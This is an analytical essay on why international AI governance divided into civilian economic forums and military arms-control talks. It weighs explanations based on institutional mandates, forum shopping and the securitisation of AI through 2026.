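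Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the expert group will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and that governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The United States had preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered the technology.

Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 governments as supporters, but Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, so fewer may have backed one outright. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the outcome of the talks as a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it. Løvold, who favours a treaty, concluded that governments would have to pursue one elsewhere. Xu had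 already raised the possibility that the talks would split, with a second track outside the convention.

Other security bodies could move faster because they did not need every military power to agree. In NATO's 2021 AI strategy, defence ministers committed their governments to principles such as lawfulness and reliability when using AI for defence and security. Allies have practical reasons to agree on such principles, since they may have to fight together and rely on one another's systems.

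In February 2023 the Dutch government hosted a summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than fifty governments, including the United States and China, endorsed its nonbinding call to action. South Korea hosted a second summit in Seoul in September 2024, where China did not endorse the outcome. The United States used the meeting in The Hague to launch its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is also voluntary and has been endorsed by more than fifty governments. They pledge, among other things, to test military AI, train the people who use it, and have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses.

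Each of these efforts was limited to military use, probably because of who took part. A defence ministry can promise how its own forces will buy, test and use a system, but it normally has no power to tell a software company what it may sell to the public. Extending the efforts to civilian use would also have meant arguing with economic ministries that wanted the civilian industry to grow. No official seems to have given this explanation, but it fits the guiding principle of 2019 and the promises that governments made.

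REAIM and the Political Declaration also fit poorly with the second explanation. The Dutch and American governments designed these initiatives without an older treaty limiting their scope, and could have covered the general-purpose models that were already in the news by February 2023. They chose to limit both to military uses of AI.

### Did mandates cause the split?

The G7 is harder to explain this way, because it has no founding treaty and no fixed mandate. Its leaders have often dealt with security. In 2002, when Russia was also a member, they set up a partnership to keep weapons of mass destruction from spreading. At their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, they issued a statement on nuclear disarmament and also launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which they assigned to their digital ministers.

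The OECD's founding treaty concerns economic growth and trade, but it has no clause excluding defence. In 2009 the OECD's members adopted guidelines on foreign investment and national security. Under these, a government may restrict an investment to protect its security, but it should not discriminate between investors, its rules should be clear, and its measures should go no further than the risk requires. This precedent weakens the second explanation, because it is evidence that the OECD could handle national security ten years before it adopted its AI principles. It also supports the explanation a little, because the members were limiting what governments could do in the name of security so that investment could continue. They were not working together to reduce a threat, so a text about dangerous AI would have been a new kind of task for the OECD.

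Even so, the OECD's members did not need an exemption to keep defence out of the 2019 AI Recommendation, and they wrote none. The principles do not discuss military use. No defence ministry had sent anyone to the expert group, which may never have considered the subject.

Security bodies' mandates were somewhat flexible too. Under Article 2 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO's members agree to encourage economic collaboration, and from 1969 the alliance ran a committee on environmental and social problems. The UN Security Council debated AI in July 2023 without legal obstacle.

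The order of events also counts against a purely legal cause. Neither the EU treaties nor the Council of Europe's statute bound Japan, which made the first proposal in 2016. Article 4(2) limited the EU but left national security to its member governments, so France, Germany, Italy and Britain were free to raise it at the G7, where they had their own seats. The exemptions in the AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty date from 2024, five years after the OECD adopted its principles, so they cannot have caused a division that was already in place.

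Older mandates better explain why the division lasted. Every member state must agree to change an EU treaty, and every party present must consent to widening the weapons talks. The Commission could gain influence over AI by treating it as a market subject but had little to gain from treating it as a military one. Once economic bodies had begun the civilian work, the division would continue unless a government that wanted to join the two tracks persuaded many others.

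Xu's account of the United Nations is the best test of this, because the UN Charter covers both peace and economic cooperation. The organisation could have discussed civilian and military AI together, but it did not. Xu traces the civilian side through the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that the General Assembly adopted by consensus in September 2024. The earliest version, the "zero draft" of 1 April 2024, used "non-military" in a passage about AI safety standards. By the third draft, in July, negotiators had limited the whole compact to the non-military domain, although no UN rule required them to.

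Xu also shows that the UN had already divided its work on information technology in the same way. Governments have discussed the security side in UN arms control talks since 1998, but they dealt with the running of the internet separately, at world summits in 2003 and 2005. Diplomats who took up AI a decade later could follow this pattern even where no law required it.

Xu argues that the two tracks produce such different results for political reasons. On weapons, the strongest military powers want to keep their advantage, while weaker states want limits before the technology spreads. In the civilian talks, governments can satisfy one another more easily with promises of development and training. Both sides therefore have a reason to keep the subjects apart, since a dispute about weapons could spoil an agreement on digital development.

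Keeping the tracks separate causes problems for technology that belongs to both. Neither UN track was designed for a commercial model that could also help an army or a terrorist. Roberts and colleagues note that a single advance in AI can bring both economic and security benefits, which is partly why governments compete over it. Xu recommends that governments prepare their positions on AI across several ministries while keeping the military and non-military questions distinct. Nothing in the EU treaties, the Council of Europe's statute or the weapons convention prevented a government from doing that in 2016.

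## Third explanation: governments chose clubs that suited them

The third explanation is that governments deliberately used the considerable freedom that treaties and mandates left them in choosing where to discuss AI. On this view, they took AI to small groups of like-minded states because they expected to get more of what they wanted there than in bodies where China, Russia or a large bloc of developing countries could object. Political scientists call this forum shopping, which means choosing the institution whose members or rules favour the outcome one wants.

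Most of the research on forum shopping concerns trade and predates any talks on AI. Cihon and colleagues applied the idea to AI in early 2020, mainly to ask whether forum shopping would help or harm. Analysts of the Trade and Technology Council have gone further and said that the United States joined it to win Europe's support against China. Nobody seems to have argued in detail that forum shopping explains the whole civilian track from Takamatsu to Hiroshima, so that claim is an interpretation of the record.

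### How forum shopping works

A government can move an issue to another body, leave a body altogether, set up a new one, or work in several at once and play them off against each other. Cihon and colleagues give intellectual property as an example. When the UN Conference on Trade and Development tried to take up the subject, rich countries pushed it towards the World Intellectual Property Organization and later the World Trade Organization (WTO), over the protests of developing countries. Once the WTO's agreement on intellectual property was in force, developing countries and campaigners tried the same tactic, raising patent issues in bodies that dealt with biodiversity, public health and human rights, whose members and mandates were closer to their interests.

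Governments may choose a forum for its later effects as well as its immediate result. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, studied governments that could bring a trade complaint either to the WTO or under a regional agreement. Some wanted a precedent that would affect only a few trading partners, some wanted one that would affect all of them, and some wanted none. Busch argued that a government considers whether a ruling will help it bring later cases against others, or help others bring cases against it. By analogy, a government with strong AI companies would want principles that it could cite to other countries but that nobody could use against those companies.

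Small states can also shop for a forum, but the practice favours strong ones, as Drezner (2007) explains in *Regime Proliferation and World Politics*. A single institution protects weaker states to some extent, because everyone knows which rules apply and can see who has broken them. When several institutions cover one subject, a government can claim to be following whichever rules it prefers. Powerful governments also have the resources to create new bodies and to put pressure on states that stay out. Drezner uses the word "viscosity" for the friction that makes it hard to change forums. As a hard test for the theory, Drezner examined the WTO's 2001 declaration on patents and public health, where links to other issues and the organisation's reputation restrained the great powers, but only temporarily.

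Drezner argues in *All Politics Is Global* that the United States and the EU have such large markets that global economic rules work when the two agree, and are fragmented or ineffective when they do not. According to Bach's (2007) review of the book, the two powers move difficult subjects to friendly settings before opponents can organise. If that fails, they form clubs with enough weight to persuade or force other states to adopt their standards. Where they disagree, they may settle for "sham standards", which are too vague to enforce. Bach notes that Drezner tested the model on only a few cases, all still developing.

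For AI, this theory predicts that the United States and the EU would work in small groups of friendly governments, leave out the states most likely to block them, and later offer the results to everyone else. Voluntary commitments are harder to predict from it. Cihon and colleagues point out that small groups can usually agree on stricter rules than large ones, so friendly governments should find it easier to agree on a treaty. Soft law makes more sense if those governments disagreed among themselves, or if they wanted to satisfy voters without binding their own companies. Cihon and colleagues cite earlier research on governments that moved an issue to a powerless forum to satisfy voters in this way.

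*The Choice of International Institutions*, by Jupille and Snidal, offers a rival account, in which governments change an institution or create a new one only when existing arrangements do not serve them, because doing so takes more effort and carries more risk than using what already exists. On that account, Japan needed no strategic motive to take AI to the OECD in 2016, because the OECD already existed and was good enough. The bodies that governments created are a better test of strategy, since governments had to decide that they were worth creating. The civilian track had two of them, the Global Partnership on AI and the Trade and Technology Council.

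### The Global Partnership on AI

The partnership grew from a Canadian and French proposal for an international panel, which the United States vetoed at the G7 in 2019, according to Cihon and colleagues. The Trump administration objected that the panel would put too much weight on regulation and hold back American innovation.

The administration changed its mind in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's use of technology against civil liberties. He also said negotiators had changed the group's scope in ways that made it acceptable to the United States.

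Schmitt's 2021 study dates the American decision to May 2019, but this seems to be a mistake. In early 2020, Cihon and colleagues still described talks on a replacement as continuing, and the G7's ministers did not agree to the launch until May 2020. The correct date puts the decision a year after the OECD adopted its principles, by which time relations between the United States and China were much worse.

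This is good evidence that rivalry with China influenced the American decision to join. It does less to explain why the partnership existed, because Canada and France had proposed the panel two years earlier for reasons of their own. The United States joined a forum it had not chosen, after using its position in the G7 to stop an earlier version. The version it joined could produce reports and research but had no power to write rules.

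The founders described the partnership in terms of human rights and shared democratic values, so governments had to accept those values to join, and this condition kept some states out. In July 2024 the members merged the partnership with the OECD's work on AI.

### Who wanted the Trade and Technology Council?

Relations between Brussels and Washington were poor in 2020, after the failure of a large free-trade negotiation and a dispute over President Trump's tariffs. European officials wanted a way to keep talking without the high stakes of another trade deal. The EU first suggested a council while Trump was in office, but his administration ignored the invitation, according to Echikson and Lilkov's *Transatlantic Trade & Technology*, which draws on interviews with officials and business representatives on both sides.

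They tried again on 2 December 2020, a few weeks after Joe Biden's election, in the European Commission's *A new EU-US agenda for global change*. The EU's foreign policy chief issued the document jointly with the Commission, so it was more than a paper by trade officials. It proposed the council as a way to reduce trade barriers, develop compatible standards and protect critical technologies, including through export controls. It separately proposed work on a "Transatlantic AI Agreement" as a blueprint for regional and global standards.

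The proposal is the clearest written evidence for the third explanation. In it, the European Commission described a transatlantic technology space as the core of "a wider coalition of like-minded democracies", facing "rival systems of digital governance". On standards and regulation, it wrote, "Where both sides agree, the world usually follows." The EU, one of the two powers in Drezner's theory, was stating something very close to that theory as policy.

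Biden accepted, and leaders launched the council in Brussels in June 2021. The separate AI agreement was not reached, and the council's working groups took up AI instead. The group on technology standards handled most of the work. According to the White House, the group on the misuse of technology covered social scoring and joint projects on trustworthy AI. Export controls stayed in a separate group.

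Brattberg (2024), in *Adaptation or Atrophy?*, writes that the EU hoped the council would promote trade, improve access to the American market and set joint standards for new technologies, while the Biden administration mainly wanted to align Europe with its policy on China. Burwell and Rodríguez (2023), in *The US-EU Trade and Technology Council*, go further, saying that the United States accepted the invitation "precisely to create a united front against China", and wonder whether the council would have existed without the threat from China. They add that the new administration had not yet defined its technology agenda, so repairing relations with Europe was part of the appeal.

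The council's structure partly reflected the American aim. Schneider-Petsinger (2022), in *Strengthening US–EU cooperation on trade and technology*, finds a China angle in eight of the ten working groups. But European officials repeatedly said they did not want a forum for "China-bashing". Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave the two sides a shared opponent. Echikson and Lilkov count 56 mentions of Russia in the statement that followed the second meeting, held near Paris that May.

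So the American government pursued a security aim through a council on trade, which is understandable given the Commission's powers over trade. But Echikson and Lilkov point out that both sides took their main decisions on export controls elsewhere. In the EU, all 27 foreign ministers had to agree on sanctions. The council helped officials coordinate but did not replace the bodies that had the legal power.

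### Why the format suited both sides

A two-party council was easy to run. Schneider-Petsinger notes that it needed no negotiating mandate or ratification, so legislators had less chance to scrutinise it. The Congressional Research Service (2024) confirms that Congress had no formal role in approving the outcomes. A treaty on AI would have needed much more political support in Washington. With only two parties, there was also less risk that others would water down what they agreed.

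The EU also liked the arrangement because it was preparing strict laws on online platforms and AI and did not want the United States to bargain over them. The statement from the first meeting protected the "regulatory autonomy" of each side. Brattberg reports that the EU repeatedly refused American requests to discuss its platform laws in the council, though American officials could still voice their concerns there. Governments also left competition policy, data privacy and digital taxes to other talks. Schneider-Petsinger thinks they did this partly to stop old disputes from derailing the new body.

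These choices fit forum shopping well, because each side kept control of the subjects it cared about most. They also explain why the council's AI texts were soft. Burwell and Rodríguez found that the council worked best on issues that did not require either side to change its domestic rules, although many companies wanted it to deliver such changes.

The same loose format made the council easy to abandon. It held six ministerial meetings, the last in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024. The fifth, in Washington that January, produced no joint statement. Echikson and Lilkov had recommended giving the council a legal basis and a permanent secretariat so that it could survive a change of government, but it still had neither at the time of the American election.

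Trump returned to office in January 2025. That March, *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, noted that at least one scheduled meeting had not taken place. It judged that the council would most likely end through neglect, since formally abolishing it would take effort and bring little political gain. In Drezner's terms, the council had almost no viscosity.

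Relations have since worsened. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, describes the White House's failed attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 as a turning point for European officials. Yet Scott also finds the two sides gradually moving closer on AI governance. This suggests that they can agree on substance without a shared forum, and that such agreement is not enough to sustain one. In November 2026, Trump's effort to upgrade a different US-led AI alliance met European resistance, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

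The council's history complicates the idea of a "like-minded" club. The members of the OECD, the Global Partnership and the council all remained democracies in 2025, but a new American government had different aims. Of the three clubs, the council depended most on close relations between Washington and Brussels, and only the council stopped meeting.

### Did companies influence the choice?

Companies may also influence which forums governments choose. Davis (2009) argues in *Overlapping Institutions in Trade Policy* that lobby groups, like governments, try to select the rules that favour their preferred outcome. AI companies stood to benefit from forums that produce voluntary texts and invite business to help write them.

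Some evidence of this comes from the OECD. Cihon and colleagues note that leading AI firms took part in its expert group but did not seem to give the same priority to UN bodies such as the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly discussion open to governments, companies and campaigners. They think it plausible that firms influence a forum's standing by choosing whether to take part. This is reasonable, but it does not show that a company persuaded a government to pick one forum over another. Trade unions and privacy groups also had seats in the expert group, and governments had taken AI to the OECD before the firms arrived.

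The Trade and Technology Council is poor evidence for industry control. Companies were interested at first, but Brattberg found that they had few chances to contribute to detailed discussions, and that many in industry and civil society gradually lost interest. One business representative told Echikson and Lilkov that the private sector received "lip service". American officials did raise complaints about EU laws that affected large American technology companies, so business interests reached the agenda through the government. However, the EU would not negotiate on those laws.

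Companies can also influence forums indirectly, by shaping what their governments want. In Drezner's model, as Bach explains it, domestic interests form the preferences that great powers pursue abroad, and the firms that fight hardest against new rules are those that cannot easily move elsewhere. A government that wanted to protect its AI industry would know without being lobbied that the OECD was safer than a treaty conference. This makes the influence hard to document, and nobody seems to have done so yet for the choice of AI forums.

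### China's own organisation

States left out of a club can build their own. At the Security Council in July 2023, China complained of exclusive clubs, and later that year it published a Global AI Governance Initiative, a declaration with no organisation to carry it out. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, and a thirteen-point plan for governing AI. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, read the proposed organisation as "competitive regime creation", a political science term for dissatisfied states building new institutions to contest the rules of existing ones.

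Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared the proposal with fourteen other AI institutions and texts. They scored how widely each opens its membership, from 0 for a narrow club to 1 for universal membership, and how much it emphasizes various principles, also from 0 to 1. They then calculated an orientation score, which can range from −2 to +3, by adding the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting those for rights and safety. A third score, out of 5, gives a point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

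| Body or text | Who may join | Breadth | Orientation | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization (proposed) | Any state | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative | Any state | 1.00 | +1.5 | 1 |
| UNESCO's recommendation | Any state | 1.00 | +1.0 | 3 |
| OECD principles | States with enough capability | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States that share its values | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
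| G7 Hiroshima process | States that share its values | 0.30 | −1.5 | 3 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that China's organisation would be the first standing body to combine universal membership, no test of values and an agenda centred on development. The general contrast with the Western clubs is convincing, but China would fill a narrower gap than they suggest. UNESCO is also open to all, and on orientation its recommendation scored only half a point below China's 2023 initiative. The researchers place the recommendation near the centre because it combines development with human rights. They also had to score the Chinese proposal from its founding statement, while several of the others were finished legal texts, and they acknowledge that early declarations tend to be broader.

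As of June 2026 the organisation was mostly a plan. It had a name, a host city and a purpose, but had not settled who would fund it or how members would make decisions.

It is harder to say that the Western clubs caused China to propose its own organisation. The timing and China's complaint fit that explanation, but Guey and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that China had long wanted to make rules for AI, so it might have proposed one even if the OECD had let it in. China was also never shut out of every forum, since it belonged to UNESCO and attended the Bletchley summit. Drezner predicted this kind of behaviour in a 2007 essay for Cato Unbound, arguing more generally that great powers create more forums and shop among them more often as their number grows. Competition for members may improve institutions, but the AI bodies are too recent to judge whether it has improved them.

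### Intent or effect?

The G20, which includes China and Russia, adopted principles drawn from the OECD's within a few weeks. This seems to count against the idea that governments wanted to keep those two countries out, since a government trying to deny them any influence would hardly have asked them to endorse its work so soon.

But this is also how a club strategy is supposed to work. The members agree on the wording first and then seek wider support for it. G20 ministers adopted their version within three weeks of the OECD's ministers, which left little time to write something different. China and Russia could accept or refuse, but they had much less chance to shape the text than they would have had at the ITU or the UN. The G20 episode therefore does little to show whether governments were following such a strategy.

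Russia is a clearer problem for the theory, because one of its officials sat on the expert group that worked on the OECD's principles. If members had chosen the OECD to keep Russia away from the drafting, they would not have given that official a seat.

Documents show governments choosing forums for their membership by 2020 and 2021, when they openly described AI as a contest between political systems. Kratsios gave China as a reason to join the Global Partnership, and the European Commission wrote of a coalition of democracies. There is no comparable statement from 2016 to 2019, when the OECD became the main forum. Japan's proposals cited the OECD's existing guidelines and did not present its membership as an advantage. The exclusion of China and Russia in those years looks more like an effect of choosing the OECD than the reason for it.

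Habit and strategy cannot be completely separated here, because earlier governments had designed these institutions with some of the same aims. After 1945 the Western powers wanted to protect the main economic institutions from the influence of other states and of the new United Nations. An official who took AI to an economic body out of habit in 2016 could therefore benefit from that older strategy without having a strategy of their own. This also makes the explanation hard to disprove, since habit and strategy would have led officials to the same institutions.

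NATO poses a different difficulty for this explanation. It is also a club of mostly like-minded states, it excludes China and Russia, and it had an AI strategy by 2021, so it would have suited governments that wanted only friendly company. Part of the answer is that Japan was not a member and the Commission could not negotiate there for the EU. Even so, a preference for clubs explains why governments avoided the United Nations much better than it explains why they kept the civilian talks out of NATO. They would have had a reason to hold those talks there only if they had thought civilian AI threatened their security.

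## Fourth explanation: officials did not yet see AI as a security threat

Before 2023, few officials saw AI as a security threat. Ministers described civilian AI as a source of growth that also posed risks to privacy, fairness and jobs, and governments do not normally take such matters to NATO or the Security Council. According to the fourth explanation, officials chose trade and economic forums because they saw AI this way.

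This explanation rests mostly on interpretation of official texts. Several scholars have studied how governments came to describe AI as a security matter, but none seems to have used that work to explain why the civilian talks went to economic bodies. Events in 2023 provided a rough test, when prominent scientists, company heads and several governments began to talk openly about catastrophic risk, meaning possible mass harm from AI through weapons misuse, cyberattack or loss of human control. If civilian AI had stayed in economic forums because officials did not see it as a security threat, this change should have moved at least some of the work elsewhere.

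### How an issue becomes a security matter

Securitisation is the process by which officials come to treat an issue as a threat that calls for security measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory in the 1990s, and *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies it to AI policy in the United States. Securitisation starts when someone with authority claims that something people value, usually the state, faces a threat to its survival. If an audience, such as a parliament or the public, accepts the claim, officials can use measures that ordinary politics would rule out, such as secrecy or emergency powers.

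Even a serious danger may never become a security issue if nobody with authority makes the case for it, while a well-made case may turn a small danger into one.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish two kinds of security talk. Talk of threats involves naming an adversary and justifies exceptional measures, while talk of risks concerns harm that might happen and justifies precautions such as monitoring. In ordinary politics, officials weigh an issue against other priorities and compromise. An economic forum can handle ordinary politics easily and risks fairly well, since regulators manage risks every day in medicine and aviation. It is poorly suited to threats, because its members would have to agree on an adversary.

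Scholars of international relations have long drawn a similar line between "high politics", which concerns a state's survival, and "low politics", such as trade. Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, treats these as labels that officials attach to a subject, following a study of EU-Russia relations. In that study, people who negotiated contracts or solved technical problems together kept cooperating while their leaders, who dealt with the other side at a distance, moved towards confrontation. Communications ministers could likewise have kept drafting AI principles while their colleagues treated chips as weapons. Max's paper is conceptual and does not test this on AI, but the Trade and Technology Council showed a similar pattern when it assigned trustworthy AI and export controls to separate working groups.

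### Civilian AI in official texts before 2023

The texts that governments adopted in these years fit the explanation well. The G7 leaders' commitments at Charlevoix and the OECD's principles were about growth, trust and inclusion. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) reports an analysis of 71 official G20 documents, from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024. The passages on AI never use the language of competition, race or rivalry. China presented AI as part of a "New Industrial Revolution", Germany looked at its use in finance and Argentina at education. Italy added accountability, privacy and fairness at work in 2021. In 2022, Indonesia included chatbots for tourists that could switch to disaster response.

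National policy was similar. The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in April 2021 set strict rules for systems that rank job applicants or decide who gets credit, but none for general-purpose models. Legislators added rules for those models later. On 4 October 2022 the White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which dealt with discrimination, privacy and the right to reach a human being. Three days later the Commerce Department imposed its controls on chip sales to China. American officials therefore already connected AI with national security, but their concern was China's access to hardware rather than the software that companies sold to the public.

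Some officials had also heard the argument for catastrophic risk and set it aside. In October 2016 a White House committee on technology considered fears about superintelligent AI and concluded that they should have little effect on current policy.

Most of this evidence comes from economic forums and the ministries that attended them, which weakens it. A digital ministers' declaration would emphasise growth and trust whatever the ministers privately feared. Turobov's own interpretation weakens the explanation further, since he thinks the G20's members deliberately kept AI separate from their rivalries. If he is right, they chose to leave out security language, and officials may have had security concerns all along.

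Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells reached a similar conclusion after coding 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press to measure how often each theme came up. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it and the president, militarisation made up 10.67% of the coded passages and regulation 3.34%. The report mentioned China 696 times. In President Biden's executive order of October 2023, militarisation made up 1.60% and regulation 20.32%. The researchers conclude that how officials describe AI depends on the institution they speak for, with security bodies talking of threats and civilian departments of risks.

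If so, the explanation may have cause and effect partly backwards. Digital ministries may have seen AI as a matter of growth and trust because they were digital ministries. The comparison is limited because the sample is small and entirely American, and the two documents are four years apart. The researchers suggested that the politics of the administration in office might matter as well as the institution, but found too little evidence to be sure.

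Other governments treated AI as a security matter before 2023. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that China's central government did so to mobilise local governments, companies and the public, drawing on old anxieties about falling behind in technology and on its concern for regime security. In Europe, *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (2023) describes how security concerns entered rules that had mostly served commercial aims, and an unresolved dispute over whether military uses should dominate AI regulation. The explanation therefore holds only in a narrower form. Officials saw rivalry and military power as security matters, but few saw an ordinary company's model as dangerous in itself.

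Japan is the hardest case for this explanation. Takaichi's proposal at Takamatsu included controllability, so at least one government was worried about loss of control seven years before the Bletchley summit. Japan took that worry to communications ministers and then to the OECD. If governments had stayed away from security forums only because they saw no danger, Japan should have raised its concern in one.

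A defender of this explanation can fairly reply that the ministry saw a risk rather than a threat, since controllability was only one principle among several and the proposal named no adversary. But this reply weakens the explanation somewhat. A telecommunications ministry was always likely to treat loss of control as a design problem for engineers, while a defence ministry might have seen the same systems differently. This makes it hard to separate how officials saw AI from which ministry they worked in.

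### What happened when concern rose in 2023

Concern rose quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March. On 30 May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and others in signing a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call this kind of claim macrosecuritisation, because the claimed threat is to humanity rather than to a single state.

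Ten days earlier, in their communiqué from Hiroshima on 20 May, the G7's leaders had told "relevant ministers" to set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a working group that would discuss generative AI with the OECD and the Global Partnership by the end of the year. Their list of suggested topics covered governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use, but not catastrophic risk. The leaders were giving political weight to work that had begun, as usual, among digital ministers, who had discussed generative AI at Takasaki, Japan, at the end of April.

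The Trade and Technology Council discussed AI at its fourth meeting, in Luleå, Sweden, on 30 and 31 May. Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission vice-president who co-chaired it, said the two sides would draft a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies within weeks. She wanted something in place sooner than the EU's AI Act, which was still years from taking effect. American and European officials then took their draft into the G7 talks, where the other members could work on it.

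Meanwhile, OECD staff surveyed the G7 governments and wrote a background report, published on 7 September. The risks that governments named most often included disinformation, intellectual property infringement and threats to privacy. This gives the explanation some support, because it suggests that many officials still had ordinary harms in mind months after the extinction statement. On the day the report came out, the G7's digital and technology ministers met online and agreed to write principles and a code for developers of advanced AI.

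On 30 October the leaders published eleven guiding principles and a longer code of conduct. The officials who drafted them had added weapons misuse and loss of control to the concerns raised that spring. Digital ministers completed the wider policy framework on 1 December. Within about five months the process had come to cover catastrophic risk, and the same ministries were still running it.

Biden signed his executive order on the day the G7 texts appeared. He used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests. He told the Commerce Department to collect the reports, so an economic department was using a security power.

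Britain took AI to the Security Council, where its foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired a debate on 18 July. Guterres supported the idea of a new UN body to govern AI, and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told members plainly that AI carried a risk of human extinction. But Russia and Brazil objected to the venue, and no member followed up with a draft resolution. A failure to see AI as a security threat can't fully explain this, because some governments resisted out of concern for their influence or for the Council's proper role.

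Britain put more effort into its own summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. There, 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, then met a smaller group of governments and companies, without China, to agree on testing new models before and after release.

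The Bletchley summit is the best evidence that the change in perception mattered. Governments had created a new venue for catastrophic risk that had no economic mandate, though it had no security mandate either. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology organised it, China sent a vice-minister for science and technology, and the American delegation included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

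The safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities, followed the same pattern. Britain and the United States announced the first two around the time of the summit, and other governments soon set up their own.

| Government | Year announced or opened | Where the institute sits |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
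| United States | 2023 | National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department |
| Japan | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency, which the trade ministry oversees |
| South Korea | 2024 | A telecommunications research institute under the science ministry |
| Canada | 2024 | Department of Innovation, Science and Economic Development |

None of the five placed its institute in a defence ministry or an intelligence agency. Security officials took part, but in a project that technology and commerce departments ran. Britain put the head of GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, on the advisory board of the taskforce that became its institute. In November 2024 the American institute began to lead a group on national security testing, whose members included the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA).

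A simple version of the fourth explanation does poorly on this test, because concern about catastrophic risk rose sharply in 2023 but most of the work stayed in the same forums. Part of the reason is that officials mostly spoke of risks, which civilian regulators are used to handling. Institutions also take time to change, and the alarm may have been less widespread than the summit made it look. Chatham House, the London research institute, has since argued that the diplomatic channels that would have to negotiate agreements on AI "remain largely unaware of AI's implications". If that is right, a few prime ministers and technology officials had changed their minds while most diplomats had not, and a test that covers only 2023 is too short.

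### The turn to security in 2025 and 2026

The AI summits moved away from catastrophic risk. South Korea and Britain hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. It still concentrated on safety, and sixteen companies promised to publish how they would manage severe risks. At the third, in Paris in February 2025, the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement, and Britain's objections included the statement's treatment of national security. India hosted the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026, by which time the key word in the summits' name had changed from "safety" to "action" and then to "impact".

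Days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to focus on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, not bias or free speech. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to handle similar security risks, evaluate foreign models and act as the industry's main contact in government. Both governments had changed how they described the problem, but neither moved its institute to another department.

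The G7's leaders went in a different direction when they met at Kananaskis, Canada, that same June. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, point out that the main result on AI was a statement on "AI for prosperity", full of words such as "growth" and "competitiveness". It included plans to speed up government use of AI and to help small businesses adopt it. It mostly left out the governance of the most advanced models, two years after the Hiroshima summit. Yet companies were reporting greater danger. Anthropic had just placed its model Claude Opus 4 under the second-highest level of its internal safety rules.

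Shamir and Khullar think the G7 could do more because its members include the main AI developers and already cooperate on security. They suggest sharing intelligence on attacks that use AI and developing export controls together. This would give an economic forum a security role, like the one the Trade and Technology Council had. The members had the authority to do this at Kananaskis but chose to focus on economic growth.

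The United Nations' work on AI remained mostly civilian. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first session was planned for Geneva in July 2026 alongside the ITU's annual AI summit. Both grew out of the Global Digital Compact, which negotiators had limited to non-military matters. The Security Council held further debates on AI in December 2024 and September 2025, but neither produced a resolution. Chatham House doubts that the panel and the dialogue can override the wishes of powerful states, and expects serious cooperation only after a crisis has made the dangers of doing nothing obvious.

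### Security agencies and companies

The largest change came inside the American government. In spring 2026 Anthropic discovered that its model Claude Mythos could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. It held back the general release and gave about 150 organisations early access so they could fix the flaws first, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Officials could now point to a model with a specific dangerous ability, which had been much harder in 2023.

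Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. Under the order, the NSA runs classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems, and its director decides which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments lead the work, while the Commerce Department is only consulted. The order rules out compulsory licences. It gives allied governments no part in the process, although G7 leaders were due to meet at Evian, in France, two weeks later.

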